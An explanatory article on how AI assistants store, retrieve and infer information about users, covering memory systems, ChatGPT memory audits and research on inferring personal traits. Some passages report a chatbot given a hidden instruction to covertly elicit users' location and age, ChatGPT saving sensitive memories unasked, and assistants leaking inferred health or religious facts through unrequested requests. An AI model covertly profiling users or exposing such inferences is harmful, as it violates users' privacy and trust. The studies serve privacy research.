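# How AI assistants model their users, from stored preferences to unasked suggestions, and how this can go wrong

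## What a user model is, and the steps from remembering to anticipating

A user model is whatever an AI assistant has stored or learned about a person and uses to decide how to treat them. It may be a line of text ("vegetarian"), a page of notes, or a set of numbers used to predict which of two hotels the person will book. Personalisation means using this model to change what the assistant does. Two people can get different answers to the same question because the assistant holds different information about them.

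Early chatbots carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. The language model, the program that produces the text, is the same for every user when training ends. Most assistants now keep a separate record for each account and give parts of it to the language model along with the user's new message. The language model then answers much as it would if the user had typed those facts again.

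OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes the 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory, compares the chatbot's answers to the same question with and without memory. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering with an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general shopping checklist and left the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommended a specific trigger. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows the feature at its best.

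### Five steps, from a seat preference to an unasked offer

User models differ mainly in how far they go beyond what the user said. We can divide this range into five steps, using an invented user named Ana as an example. She books a trip through an AI assistant every few weeks.

Ana tells the assistant to remember that she wants aisle seats, and the assistant saves the instruction as she stated it. This is a stored preference. She would recognise it if she saw it, and she can withdraw it. It can still go out of date, or the assistant can apply it where it doesn't fit, such as on a flight over the Alps, when she might like a window seat.

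While planning a weekend in Portugal, Ana mentions that she will be staying with her sister, who lives in Lisbon. She does not ask the assistant to remember this, but it saves the note "sister lives in Lisbon". A note written from a conversation without a request is an extracted memory. Ana supplied the fact, but software selected it and worded the note.

Over several months, Ana picks flights with long connections, asks twice about baggage fees and drops a hotel when its price goes up. The assistant concludes that she is short of money. This is an inferred trait, because she never said so, and it may be wrong. Her employer may cap her expenses, or she may just enjoy a bargain. If the assistant acts on the inference by leaving out direct flights, she has no obvious way to find out why she stopped seeing them.

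The assistant also has a log of what Ana booked and when. From it, the system learns that she takes the first option offered when she books late at night. This is a choice model, a learned prediction of what this user will choose or do in a given situation. It doesn't describe what Ana wants, because the prediction is the same whether she is tired at that hour or the first option has usually been a good one. An assistant could use it to put the flight that suits her best at the top of the list, or just as easily to put another flight there.

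Then the fare to Lisbon drops, her calendar shows a free weekend, and the assistant messages her to offer a cheap flight with an aisle seat. This is a proactive suggestion, an offer or action that the assistant starts without a request.

| Step | What the assistant keeps | Where it comes from | What it lets the assistant do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored preference | "Aisle seats" | Ana's explicit instruction | Follow the instruction without asking again |
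| Extracted memory | "Sister lives in Lisbon" | A remark Ana made in passing | Bring up relevant facts in later conversations |
| Inferred trait | "Money is tight" | A pattern across her questions and bookings | Adapt answers to something she never stated |
| Choice model | Late at night, she takes the first option | A record of her past choices | Predict her response before making an offer |
| Proactive suggestion | The offer, and what she did with it | Any of the above, plus an event such as a fare drop | Start the exchange itself |

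The steps are ordered by how far they go beyond what Ana said. Later steps aren't always technically harder, since a calendar reminder is a proactive suggestion and needs only a date. The boundaries between steps are also blurry. For example, OpenAI lists "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, because the user states where they live and ChatGPT infers that they will want local results.

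*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that takes screenshots of a person's computer and turns them into plain sentences about that person, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. When an invitation to a friend's wedding appears on the screen, the sentence "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets a score of 1.0 because the invitation is visible. The sentence that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because it is inferred and not written anywhere. Without being asked, Gumbo, an assistant that runs on this user model, found the paper's first author a place to rent a suit within budget. The confidence scores matter because a wrong guess does little harm if the assistant only offers to look at suits, but would do more if it bought one without being asked.

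### Earlier systems

Computer scientists were building user models decades before chatbots could hold a conversation. Elaine Rich described one of the first in a 1979 paper, *User Modeling via Stereotypes*. Her program, Grundy, acted as a librarian. It asked new users to describe themselves in a few words and matched those words to stereotypes, which were sets of guesses about a type of reader, with a confidence rating for each guess. It then recommended a novel. If the reader turned the book down, Grundy asked why and adjusted its guesses. Most of what Grundy stored about a reader was therefore inferred, and the practice of rating confidence in each inference continues in Gumbo.

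In Microsoft's Lumière project, which started in 1993, Eric Horvitz and colleagues took up the harder problem of when to offer help. They watched people struggle with a spreadsheet and built a probabilistic model from their observations. The model used pauses, undone actions and aimless browsing through menus to estimate what the person was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. Horvitz later worked out a general rule for weighing the benefits of interrupting someone against the drawbacks, and he co-wrote the paper on Gumbo.

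Microsoft released a much reduced version of Lumière to the public in Office 97. It was an animated Office Assistant, whose default character was a paperclip that people called Clippy. The product team used Lumière's methods to interpret typed questions, but used simpler rules to decide when to volunteer advice. They also left out the lasting profile of each user, so Clippy offered help with a letter to someone who had written hundreds of them. Microsoft switched the assistant off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. Because Clippy had almost no user model, we can't infer much from its failure about how people would have received unasked help from a well-informed version.

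The choice model developed in recommender systems, the software that picks films, products or articles for each visitor. In 1994 the GroupLens project predicted how much a reader would like a news posting by using ratings from other readers who had agreed with that reader before. Online shops and video services adopted the approach, and in 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut the error of its film-rating predictions by ten per cent. These systems represent a person as a row of numbers fitted to past behaviour, so they need no description in words. Over time the companies relied less on star ratings and more on implicit feedback, meaning behaviour they could treat as a rating, such as accepting, ignoring or dismissing a suggestion.

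All of these systems worked in one narrow domain. A film service had no use for the fact that a customer's sister lives in Lisbon. Shaikh and colleagues mainly criticize earlier user models for this narrowness. They contrast them with older visions such as Apple's Knowledge Navigator, an imagined assistant that looks up material while its owner puzzles over a question and holds back a phone call when the owner is concentrating. Language models removed much of this limitation. They can process emails, screenshots and chats about holidays, write down what follows from each, and apply a note from one part of a person's life to a question about another.

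### What current products do

Memory came first. ChatGPT users could already write down standing preferences in a custom instructions setting when OpenAI began testing a memory feature in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the test covered hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users. It pointed to a commercial motive as well as convenience, because a detailed history makes a customer less likely to leave. The version OpenAI launched that April saved notes only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July".

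In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without any cue. That May, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the resulting summary, which had headings for response preferences, past topics, "helpful user insights" and interaction metadata. In one entry, ChatGPT had written that the user sometimes takes a light-hearted or theatrical approach but always expects practical content underneath. This was an inference, since people don't tell a chatbot that about themselves. Within about a year, ChatGPT's memory had gone from stored preferences to extracted memories to inferred traits, all under one product name.

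OpenAI released a rebuilt version of dreaming on 4 June 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reported that ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile of the user, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. OpenAI says the system has to handle memories for hundreds of millions of people. That makes memory by far the most widely used form of user model in AI assistants, among those for which a company has given a figure.

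Proactive suggestions have had a more uneven history. On 25 September 2025 OpenAI released Pulse, a preview for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Each night Pulse went through a user's memory, chats and feedback, along with email and calendar if the user had connected them, and researched whatever looked relevant. In the morning it delivered the results as a set of cards. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), a student describes chatting about scheduling time off in Taiwan and getting a card the next day on when train tickets there go on sale. OpenAI argued that a chatbot that only answers is limited by what people know to ask for. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, argued in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that chat requires people to give specific instructions and to understand what the AI can do, and that many people can do neither very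 well.

Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) objected that nobody wants a bot to pester them, citing Clippy as the precedent, and noted that some users already found ChatGPT's memory intrusive. Pulse did not last long enough to show whether the objection was right. OpenAI had hoped to bring it to everyone, but it was still a Pro feature when the company announced its retirement on 17 June 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* says the company learned that proactive features work best when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer, but it gives no usage figures. OpenAI pointed users to scheduled tasks, where a person can ask once for a briefing and receive it every day. This is less proactive than Pulse, since the user has to ask first and the assistant chooses only the contents.

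The retreat was brief, and by August some paying users were seeing suggestions on ChatGPT's home page drawn from their conversations and connected tools. That month, OpenAI also introduced an optional Computer History feature for Macs, which records what a user does in selected apps and websites, though not as screenshots. In October, it added a feature to Codex, its programming tool, that suggests the user's next message, which the user can accept with the Tab key. Like the choice model, this feature predicts what the user will do next, but it relies on the current conversation rather than a long record of the person.

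Meta shifted the competition to personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, presents Muse as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". It can send emails, book appointments, plan travel, order groceries and telephone customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), and users have posted about Muse finding forgotten subscriptions and lowering their internet bills. It cannot shop on Amazon, which has refused it access. On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That is fast uptake for six weeks, though people who set up an account may not use it regularly.

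OpenAI answered on 29 September with Dots. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can suggest next steps or complete them while the user is away (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). From late October, some American users could let their Dot text them, including with updates they had not requested. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of its Plus plan, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). It also extended Dots to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, where Pro subscribers had been left out of the September launch.

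OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a use very close to Ana's flight. A Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user must have given it access to the purchase, but does not have to think of asking. Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of such agents, writes in *Dots opens up* that after a quick set-up and no further input, notifications began to arrive with observations Ortiz found amazing. This is one person's impression from the first weeks of a new product.

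Google started with the phone and the data it already held. In 2012, its Google Now cards were showing people their commute and flight times without a query. In August 2025, it released Magic Cue on its Pixel 10 phones, which can show a booking from the user's email when they call the airline. In January 2026, it introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets users connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to its Gemini assistant. Someone in Ana's position would have little to tell such an assistant at the start, since her inbox may already contain years of booking confirmations.

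## How preferences are stored and recalled

An assistant may have access to years of Ana's messages and booking confirmations, but its language model can use only what is in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The simplest approach is to put everything in the prompt. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, measured the delay this causes for conversations of about 26,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One answer in twenty took more than 17 seconds with the whole conversation in the prompt, compared with more than 1.4 seconds when a few short notes replaced it. Ana's history would be much longer than 26,000 tokens, and her remark about her sister would be among hundreds of questions about fares and visas. Developers therefore build memory systems, which write short notes and look up a few of them for each new question.

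### Following one note through the system

Mem0 is a memory system that developers can add to their own products. Suppose Ana mentions her sister in Lisbon to an assistant that uses it. After each exchange, Mem0 gives a language model Ana's message, the assistant's reply, the ten messages before them, and a running summary of the conversation. The model writes down any facts that seem worth keeping, such as "User's sister lives in Lisbon". Which facts it records depends on which model is used and on its instructions.

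Before storing the note, Mem0 compares it with the notes it already has. It turns the note into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top half multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom half corrects for the overall size of the numbers. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

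Mem0 finds the ten stored notes most similar to the new one. The language model then adds the new note, uses it to extend an old one, deletes an old note that it contradicts, or changes nothing. For example, if Mem0 already had the note "User has a sister", the language model would probably extend it.

In May, Ana asks where she should stay in Lisbon. The system turns her question into an embedding too and fetches the notes closest to it. The note about her sister should come near the top, since it mentions Lisbon. If Ana had asked for ideas for a cheap long weekend, the same note would probably rank much lower, even though a free bed in Lisbon would suit her well. The search finds notes that resemble the question, which aren't always the ones that would improve the answer.

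Finally, the software adds the retrieved notes to the prompt, for example as a bulleted list above the question. The prompt doesn't include the conversation the notes came from, so the language model can't check them.

### Plain text, a graph or a labelled record

In its basic form, Mem0 stores notes as plain sentences. Its competitor Zep stores a knowledge graph, a network in which each fact links two things. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", which becomes one entry for Kendra, another for the shoes and a link between them. For Ana, a link would connect her sister to Lisbon.

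Zep also keeps the original messages, so a developer can trace a fact back to the words it came from (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). Each link can store four times: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it and when Zep marked it as out of date. To find facts for a new question, Zep searches by meaning and by matching words, and also follows links from people and things that came up recently. Following links could lead from Ana to her sister to Lisbon even if the question didn't mention a city.

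MemOS, proposed by Li, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Memory-Augmented Generation (MAG) in Large Language Models (Short Version)*, treats memories more like files on a computer and attaches a set of labels to each one. The labels record when the system created the memory, whether it came from the user or the model's own output, who may read it, how sensitive it is, how often the assistant has used it and what earlier versions looked like. A memory can also have an expiry date or fade if the assistant stops using it. Ana's seat preference could then stay indefinitely, while her plans for one weekend could expire the following Monday.

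Li and colleagues also propose moving stable, often-used knowledge from text into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They acknowledge that knowledge in weights is hard to interpret and update. If a preference ended up there, Ana could no longer read it as a line of text. The paper describes a design and contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well any of this works.

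In March 2026, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues ran invented conversations through the commercial versions of all three systems, and they published some of the resulting notes in *Recalling Too Well* (2026). The table follows the style of those notes to show what each system might store about Ana, and what its design allows it to do when her sister moves.

| System | Possible note about Ana | After Ana mentions that her sister has moved to Porto |
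|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | "User is planning a weekend in Portugal and will stay with their sister, who lives in Lisbon." | Deletes or rewrites the note |
| Zep | "Ana's sister lives in Lisbon", with a start date and no end date | Adds an end date to the Lisbon link and creates a Porto link |
| MemOS | "On March 3, 2026, the user shared that they would stay with their sister, who lives in Lisbon." | Saves a new version and can keep the old one |

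It's not clear that a graph is better than plain text. Chhikara and colleagues also built a version of Mem0 with a graph, but it scored only 68.4% overall on a recall test, against 66.9% for the version without one. The graph version did better on questions about dates and the order of events (58.1% against 55.5%) but worse on questions that required combining facts from several conversations (47.2% against 51.2%).

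### What extraction leaves out, and how notes go stale

Extraction discards most of a conversation. Bensal and colleagues used discussions of moral dilemmas with up to four messages from each side, and Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per discussion, totalling 47 tokens.

Stored notes are especially likely to leave out what the assistant said. Mem0 mainly records what the user claims. If Ana insists that she can enter Morocco without a passport and the assistant corrects her, the note may include her belief but not the correction, which can make the assistant more likely to agree with her mistake later. Zep keeps more of what the assistant said but still loses some. When Rasmussen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about things the assistant had said earlier, it answered 94.6% of the questions correctly with the full history in its prompt and 80.4% with Zep's notes.

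Stored preferences can also lack reasons and dates. If Ana asks for an aisle seat because she has sprained her knee, the note "prefers aisle seats" may remain after she recovers. When Chhikara and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory in 2025, most of its notes had no dates, although the researchers had explicitly asked for them. ChatGPT scored only 21.7% on questions about time. OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature, so this result mainly illustrates why dates matter.

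A note about Ana can go out of date when her life changes. Mem0 deletes outdated notes and Zep gives them end dates, but both depend on Ana mentioning the change and on a language model detecting that it contradicts an older note. The contradiction is easy to detect in "My sister has moved to Porto" but harder in "I'm seeing my sister in Porto", because her sister could be there on holiday. If the model wrongly treats the visit as a move, Zep still has the old fact, whereas Mem0 may have deleted it. An expiry date, as in MemOS, would remove outdated notes even if Ana never mentioned the change, but it would also remove notes that are still true.

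*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep and similar systems for recording when facts were true but ignoring those dates when they search, so outdated facts can resurface. However, Zep prints the dates beside each fact in the prompt, where the language model can take them into account. Whether it does seems to depend on the model. On questions about facts that had changed, Zep's notes raised GPT-4o's score from 78.2% to 83.3%, but lowered that of the smaller GPT-4o mini from 76.9% to 74.4%.

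### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Outsiders can rarely see what a commercial assistant has stored. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained this data through the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. They used the research platform Prolific to recruit 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The users requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. The files showed each time ChatGPT had saved a memory and which message had prompted it. They contained 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 users.

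The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget" to see who had initiated each memory. They found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without a detectable request, so extracted memories made up nearly all of the total.

A keyword search misses requests phrased without a keyword, such as "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and wrongly counts sentences that contain one but aren't requests, such as "I can't remember the name of the hotel". The keywords that Dash and colleagues list are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the search would have to miss hundreds of requests to change the overall result.

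The researchers used GPT-4o to label the contents of the memories. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them. It found data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion, in 7%, and 54% of users had at least one memory of this kind. These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%.

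GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories, a figure that covers both everyday and intimate details. Nearly three quarters of these memories recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so Ana's wish for an aisle seat would probably count. Some were much more intimate, such as a note about a user's fear of failure when making career decisions.

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. They describe this result as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users said. But a long history contains most common words, so even a false memory could have a high overlap. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

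In the paper's other, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. That's a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for a friend. Some of the memories rated unsupported may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

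OpenAI's own policy allowed most of this, although the 96% figure may surprise users. In January 2026, Dash and colleagues found that the company's Memory FAQ told users ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". But OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively, and the audit suggests that ChatGPT sometimes did so anyway. About 140 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were labelled as sensitive, and users made only 84 detectable requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories on its own, assuming the labels are right.

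*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reported a larger audit in September. Participants from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026, which contained 7,051 memory updates from 766 users. The researchers searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and classified 95.36% of the updates as unrequested. The English keywords therefore probably don't explain much of the earlier result. The researchers argue that the high share of unrequested updates contradicts OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. That goes too far, because the FAQ containing this assurance also told users about automatic saving.

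Their findings on health need more caution. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, classified 41% of the memory updates as health disclosures, but 62% of those were in a category for age, gender or occupation. Without that category, the share falls to about 16%, and almost half of what remains concerns habits such as diet and exercise. The model also gave 82% of all updates its lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health data, so at least 1,600 updates must have received both that score and a health label. Zaman and Hoque checked 200 cases by hand and judged the model right in 94% of them, which is hard to reconcile with so many contradictory labels.

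Zaman and Hoque also argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. One example is a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", without any record of when the cough began or whether it has cleared up. This error is plausible, but they support it only with examples, altered to protect privacy, and don't count how often it happens. Their totals offer little sign that ChatGPT is more likely to save sensitive material. Symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and the share of high-risk entries was 3.6% in both.

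Neither group of users represents ChatGPT users in general. All were recruited online, could export their data and were willing to share it, and most were men. Both audits also cover the older memory feature, before OpenAI switched to a prose profile in June 2026. Zaman and Hoque report that, to their knowledge, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes individual memories. If so, researchers can't repeat either audit in the same way on the current version.

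### How well assistants recall preferences

Most memory benchmarks test whether an assistant can recall a fact more than whether it uses that fact. For example, an assistant could recall that Ana's sister lives in Lisbon when asked, but still recommend a hotel there without considering that Ana might stay with her sister.

In March 2026, Bensal and colleagues tested recall with 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten long conversations, each question with ten options. The assistant got 73.6% right using Mem0's notes, and 75.2% when Mem0 processed the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The best method, which used prose summaries instead of notes, scored 75.7%, so it still got about one question in four wrong. The researchers used these scores only to compare methods under the same conditions, and they caution against comparing them with results from other papers.

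In an earlier test, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) used an open-ended version of the same benchmark, LoCoMo, with another language model grading the answers. The full conversation scored 72.9%, compared with 66.9% for Mem0, 66.0% for Zep and 52.9% for ChatGPT's memory. The notes saved time but were somewhat less accurate than the full conversation.

Rasmussen and colleagues found the opposite with LongMemEval, a benchmark with much longer histories of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 60.2% with the full history and 71.2% with Zep's notes. One likely reason is that language models at the time had more trouble finding a relevant detail in longer texts. Each team tested its own company's product, so we should be careful about the exact size of the gains.

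LongMemEval also has preference questions, which ask for advice that should reflect something the user mentioned earlier. GPT-4o scored 20.0% on these with the full history and 56.7% with Zep's notes. On questions about facts the user had stated, it scored 81.4% with the full history and 92.9% with the notes. The gap suggests that using a preference was considerably harder for GPT-4o than repeating a fact, even when the preference was in its prompt. The tests date from December 2024 and January 2025, and current models are far more capable, so today's scores are probably higher.

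## How assistants infer what users have not told them

An assistant's inference about a user, such as that Ana is short of money, can be wrong even if every booking in its records is right. Some systems write these inferences down as sentences, which a person can read and correct. In other cases, the language model changes its answers in response to cues in the user's messages without writing an inference down.

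### From screenshots to statements about a person

The Gumbo assistant is built on the General User Model (GUM), which Shaikh and colleagues describe in enough detail to follow an inference from start to finish. When the user types or clicks, GUM takes a screenshot. A model that can process images then describes in text which programs are open, what is on the page and what the user has been doing over the last few screens. GUM can also take in notifications and emails. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles the later steps.

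Before GUM draws any conclusions, an audit step screens out material that the user would not expect it to record. The audit applies contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness does not expect the doctor to tell the patient's employer. GUM uses Llama to assess five things about each observation: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what kind of data it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether GUM should receive it. Llama bases these assessments on what GUM has already recorded about the user's habits. If someone types a bank password and GUM has recorded that this person discusses money only with a spouse, the audit should block the observation. The audit therefore depends on the user model it is meant to protect,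 and it has little information to use in the first days.

Next, Llama writes out its reasoning and then a single statement about the user, called a proposition. It rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and GUM rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The researchers instruct Llama to be cautious, because the user may have only glanced at an application on the screen, and to give ratings of 8 or more only when the evidence is explicit and direct.

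GUM then searches for older propositions that the new one might support or contradict, and Llama rewrites them where necessary. In one example, GUM holds the proposition that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, rated 6, and adds another, also rated 6, that the user sent a colleague ice cream recipes during a meeting. The revised proposition is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", rated 10. Two observations make a habit more likely than one, but the revised proposition also claims more than either of the old ones, which is a reason for less confidence. It is hard to see what direct evidence would justify a 10.

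Each proposition also has a decay score, so that passing facts drop down the search results. GUM multiplies a proposition's relevance by

γ = exp(−α · k · age)

where α is the decay score, k is 2 and age is in days. With an α of 0.6, a proposition keeps about 30% of its relevance after one day. With an α of 1.0, it keeps about 14%, so a higher score means faster fading. Elsewhere, however, Shaikh and colleagues give "Author is a Ph.D. student" a score of 1.0 as an example of slow decay, and give 0.6 to a short-lived debugging task. If GUM used those scores in this formula, the degree would fade before the bug. One of the two descriptions must be the wrong way round.

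### One chain of inference

GUM infers several further propositions from the wedding invitation in the first section. The table gives the researchers' confidence scores, adds a way each inference could fail, and multiplies the scores to show how quickly doubt builds up.

| Proposition | Confidence | How it could be wrong | Chance that everything so far is true, if the links are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
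| The user is invited to a friend's wedding | 1.0 | GUM misreads the screen | 1.0 |
| The user is probably going | 0.8 | The user declines | 0.8 |
| The user owns no suitable formal wear | 0.6 | The user was browsing clothes for someone else | 0.48 |
| The user needs to budget | 0.5 | The user checks the bank balance out of habit | 0.24 |

Gumbo's suggestion of a cheap suit rental fits the user's situation fully only if all four are true. The links probably aren't independent, since a person who looks at formal clothes soon after an invitation is more likely to be going. The general rule for three links is

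P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The result can be higher or lower than 0.24, but it can't exceed the lowest individual score, which is 0.5. The same rule applies to "User needs to buy or rent a suit", which requires that the user is going and has no suit in the wardrobe. Its confidence should be no higher than 0.6, and GUM's score of 0.4 is within that limit.

However, GUM has Llama score each proposition by judgement instead of doing this calculation, and nothing in the design forces a conclusion to score lower than the assumptions behind it. Gumbo then has Llama estimate how likely the user is to value a suggestion, and weighs this against how disruptive the interruption would be.

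### Tests on 18 inboxes and five computers

Shaikh and colleagues first tested GUM on email. Eighteen people each gave it the last 200 messages from their main Gmail inbox and judged 30 propositions as true or false. Ten came from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. The participants judged 76.15% of the full system's propositions accurate on average, and all of those with the highest confidence.

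The simpler versions were about as accurate, at 74.41% without searching or revising and 73.28% with revising alone. The full system did better on the confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The full system scored 0.17 and the version that only revised scored 0.36, where lower is better. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that GUM is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. This conclusion is generous, because a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 without reading it would score about 0.18.

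The 100% result at top confidence is also uncertain, because it may rest on only about 20 judgements. Each person judged just ten propositions from the full system, and the researchers spread these across confidence levels. If GUM were wrong one time in ten at the top level, it would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in eight.

Some of the accurate propositions were easy to get right because most adults would agree with them. Two examples are that the participant values their privacy and that they know investments can lose money.

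In the second test, five people let the system observe their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.28. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, within the margin of error. Most of the error came from low confidence in propositions that turned out to be true. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for an assistant that acts on its guesses, but it means we can't read a confidence of 0.4 as a 40% chance.

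In these tests, an openly available model drew mostly correct conclusions about a particular group of people. Most of the 18 came from an academic institution, and their median age was 26. The five knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the person behind it. Samples this small aren't enough to estimate how often GUM would be wrong about a pensioner or a family that shares a computer, and they are likely to miss rare but serious errors.

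GUM mistakenly treated a phishing email as evidence of one participant's interests, with fairly high confidence. Anyone who can email a user can therefore influence what such a system concludes about that user. Other participants complained that their inboxes did not represent their lives, and some user models gave too much weight to a hobby or a recent purchase.

Participants also flagged 7 of the 180 propositions from the full system as privacy violations that the audit had let through. At that rate, a user model with 1,000 propositions would contain about 40 that the user objected to. In the five-day test, GUM saved inferences about sensitive topics because one participant had already discussed those topics with other people. That participant wanted a stricter standard for the assistant than for friends, and a way to check the audit itself.

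### Guessing age, place and income from text

An assistant can infer a lot from text alone. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes of each user. When given an invented comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

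GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time overall. It scored 97.8% on sex, 86.2% on location, 78.3% on age and 62.5% on income, although there were only 40 income labels. A guess counted as correct if it matched the researchers' label, which they had assigned by reading the Reddit users' comments, without asking the users themselves. The researchers chose forums where personal details were likely to come up, and scored only the labels they were at least quite certain of. GPT-4 could therefore match a careful human reader when the text contained good clues, but its accuracy would probably be lower for a random user, whose messages may contain none.

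Anonymising text often leaves these clues in place. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that deleted places, dates, ages and names, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only to about 55%. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that such tools do little against implicit clues, like a landmark that exists in only one city.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses a short post to show how weak clues can together reveal a writer's location and age. The writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. Many cities have an industrial area, but the three details together point to Doha. The writer also recalls coming home from school and watching the 2010 Asian Games. Someone aged 12 to 17 then would be 28 to 33 in 2026, which is the age range inferred in the paper.

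An assistant can also ask for the clues it lacks. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out where users lived and their age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and 20 invented users, who were told not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. A travel assistant could easily disguise such questions, since Ana expects it to ask where she is flying from and who is coming with her.

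A language model that must give an answer will produce one even when the text doesn't support it. The instructions in *GraphProfiler* (2026) address this by letting the model answer "Unknown" and asking it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. They allow it to use indirect clues if these are concrete, but not to guess from stereotypes. The line between the two is hard to draw. For example, most people who mention "my husband" are women, but inferring a user's gender from that phrase will be wrong for every man married to a man.

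In 2025, indirect inference of this kind made up only 5.8% of published research on privacy and language models, according to *Position* (2025). *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that act for their users. It gave current models a memory file about an invented person, including three activity records that pointed to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message, such as one from a travel coordinator. In one example, it requested a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, although the task didn't require either. A second language model read only the reply and tried to guess the sensitive fact.

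With instructions to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash stated the sensitive fact outright in under 1% of cases. But the second model, which tried to guess the fact from their replies, included it among its three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. These figures are what remained after the researchers subtracted the rate for the same people without the sensitive records. A case counted if any of five replies gave the fact away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Some clues were nearly explicit, such as a mention of carrying insulin on board. Even so, the results show that an assistant can use private records to make special requests nobody asked for, and so reveal its inference to a stranger.

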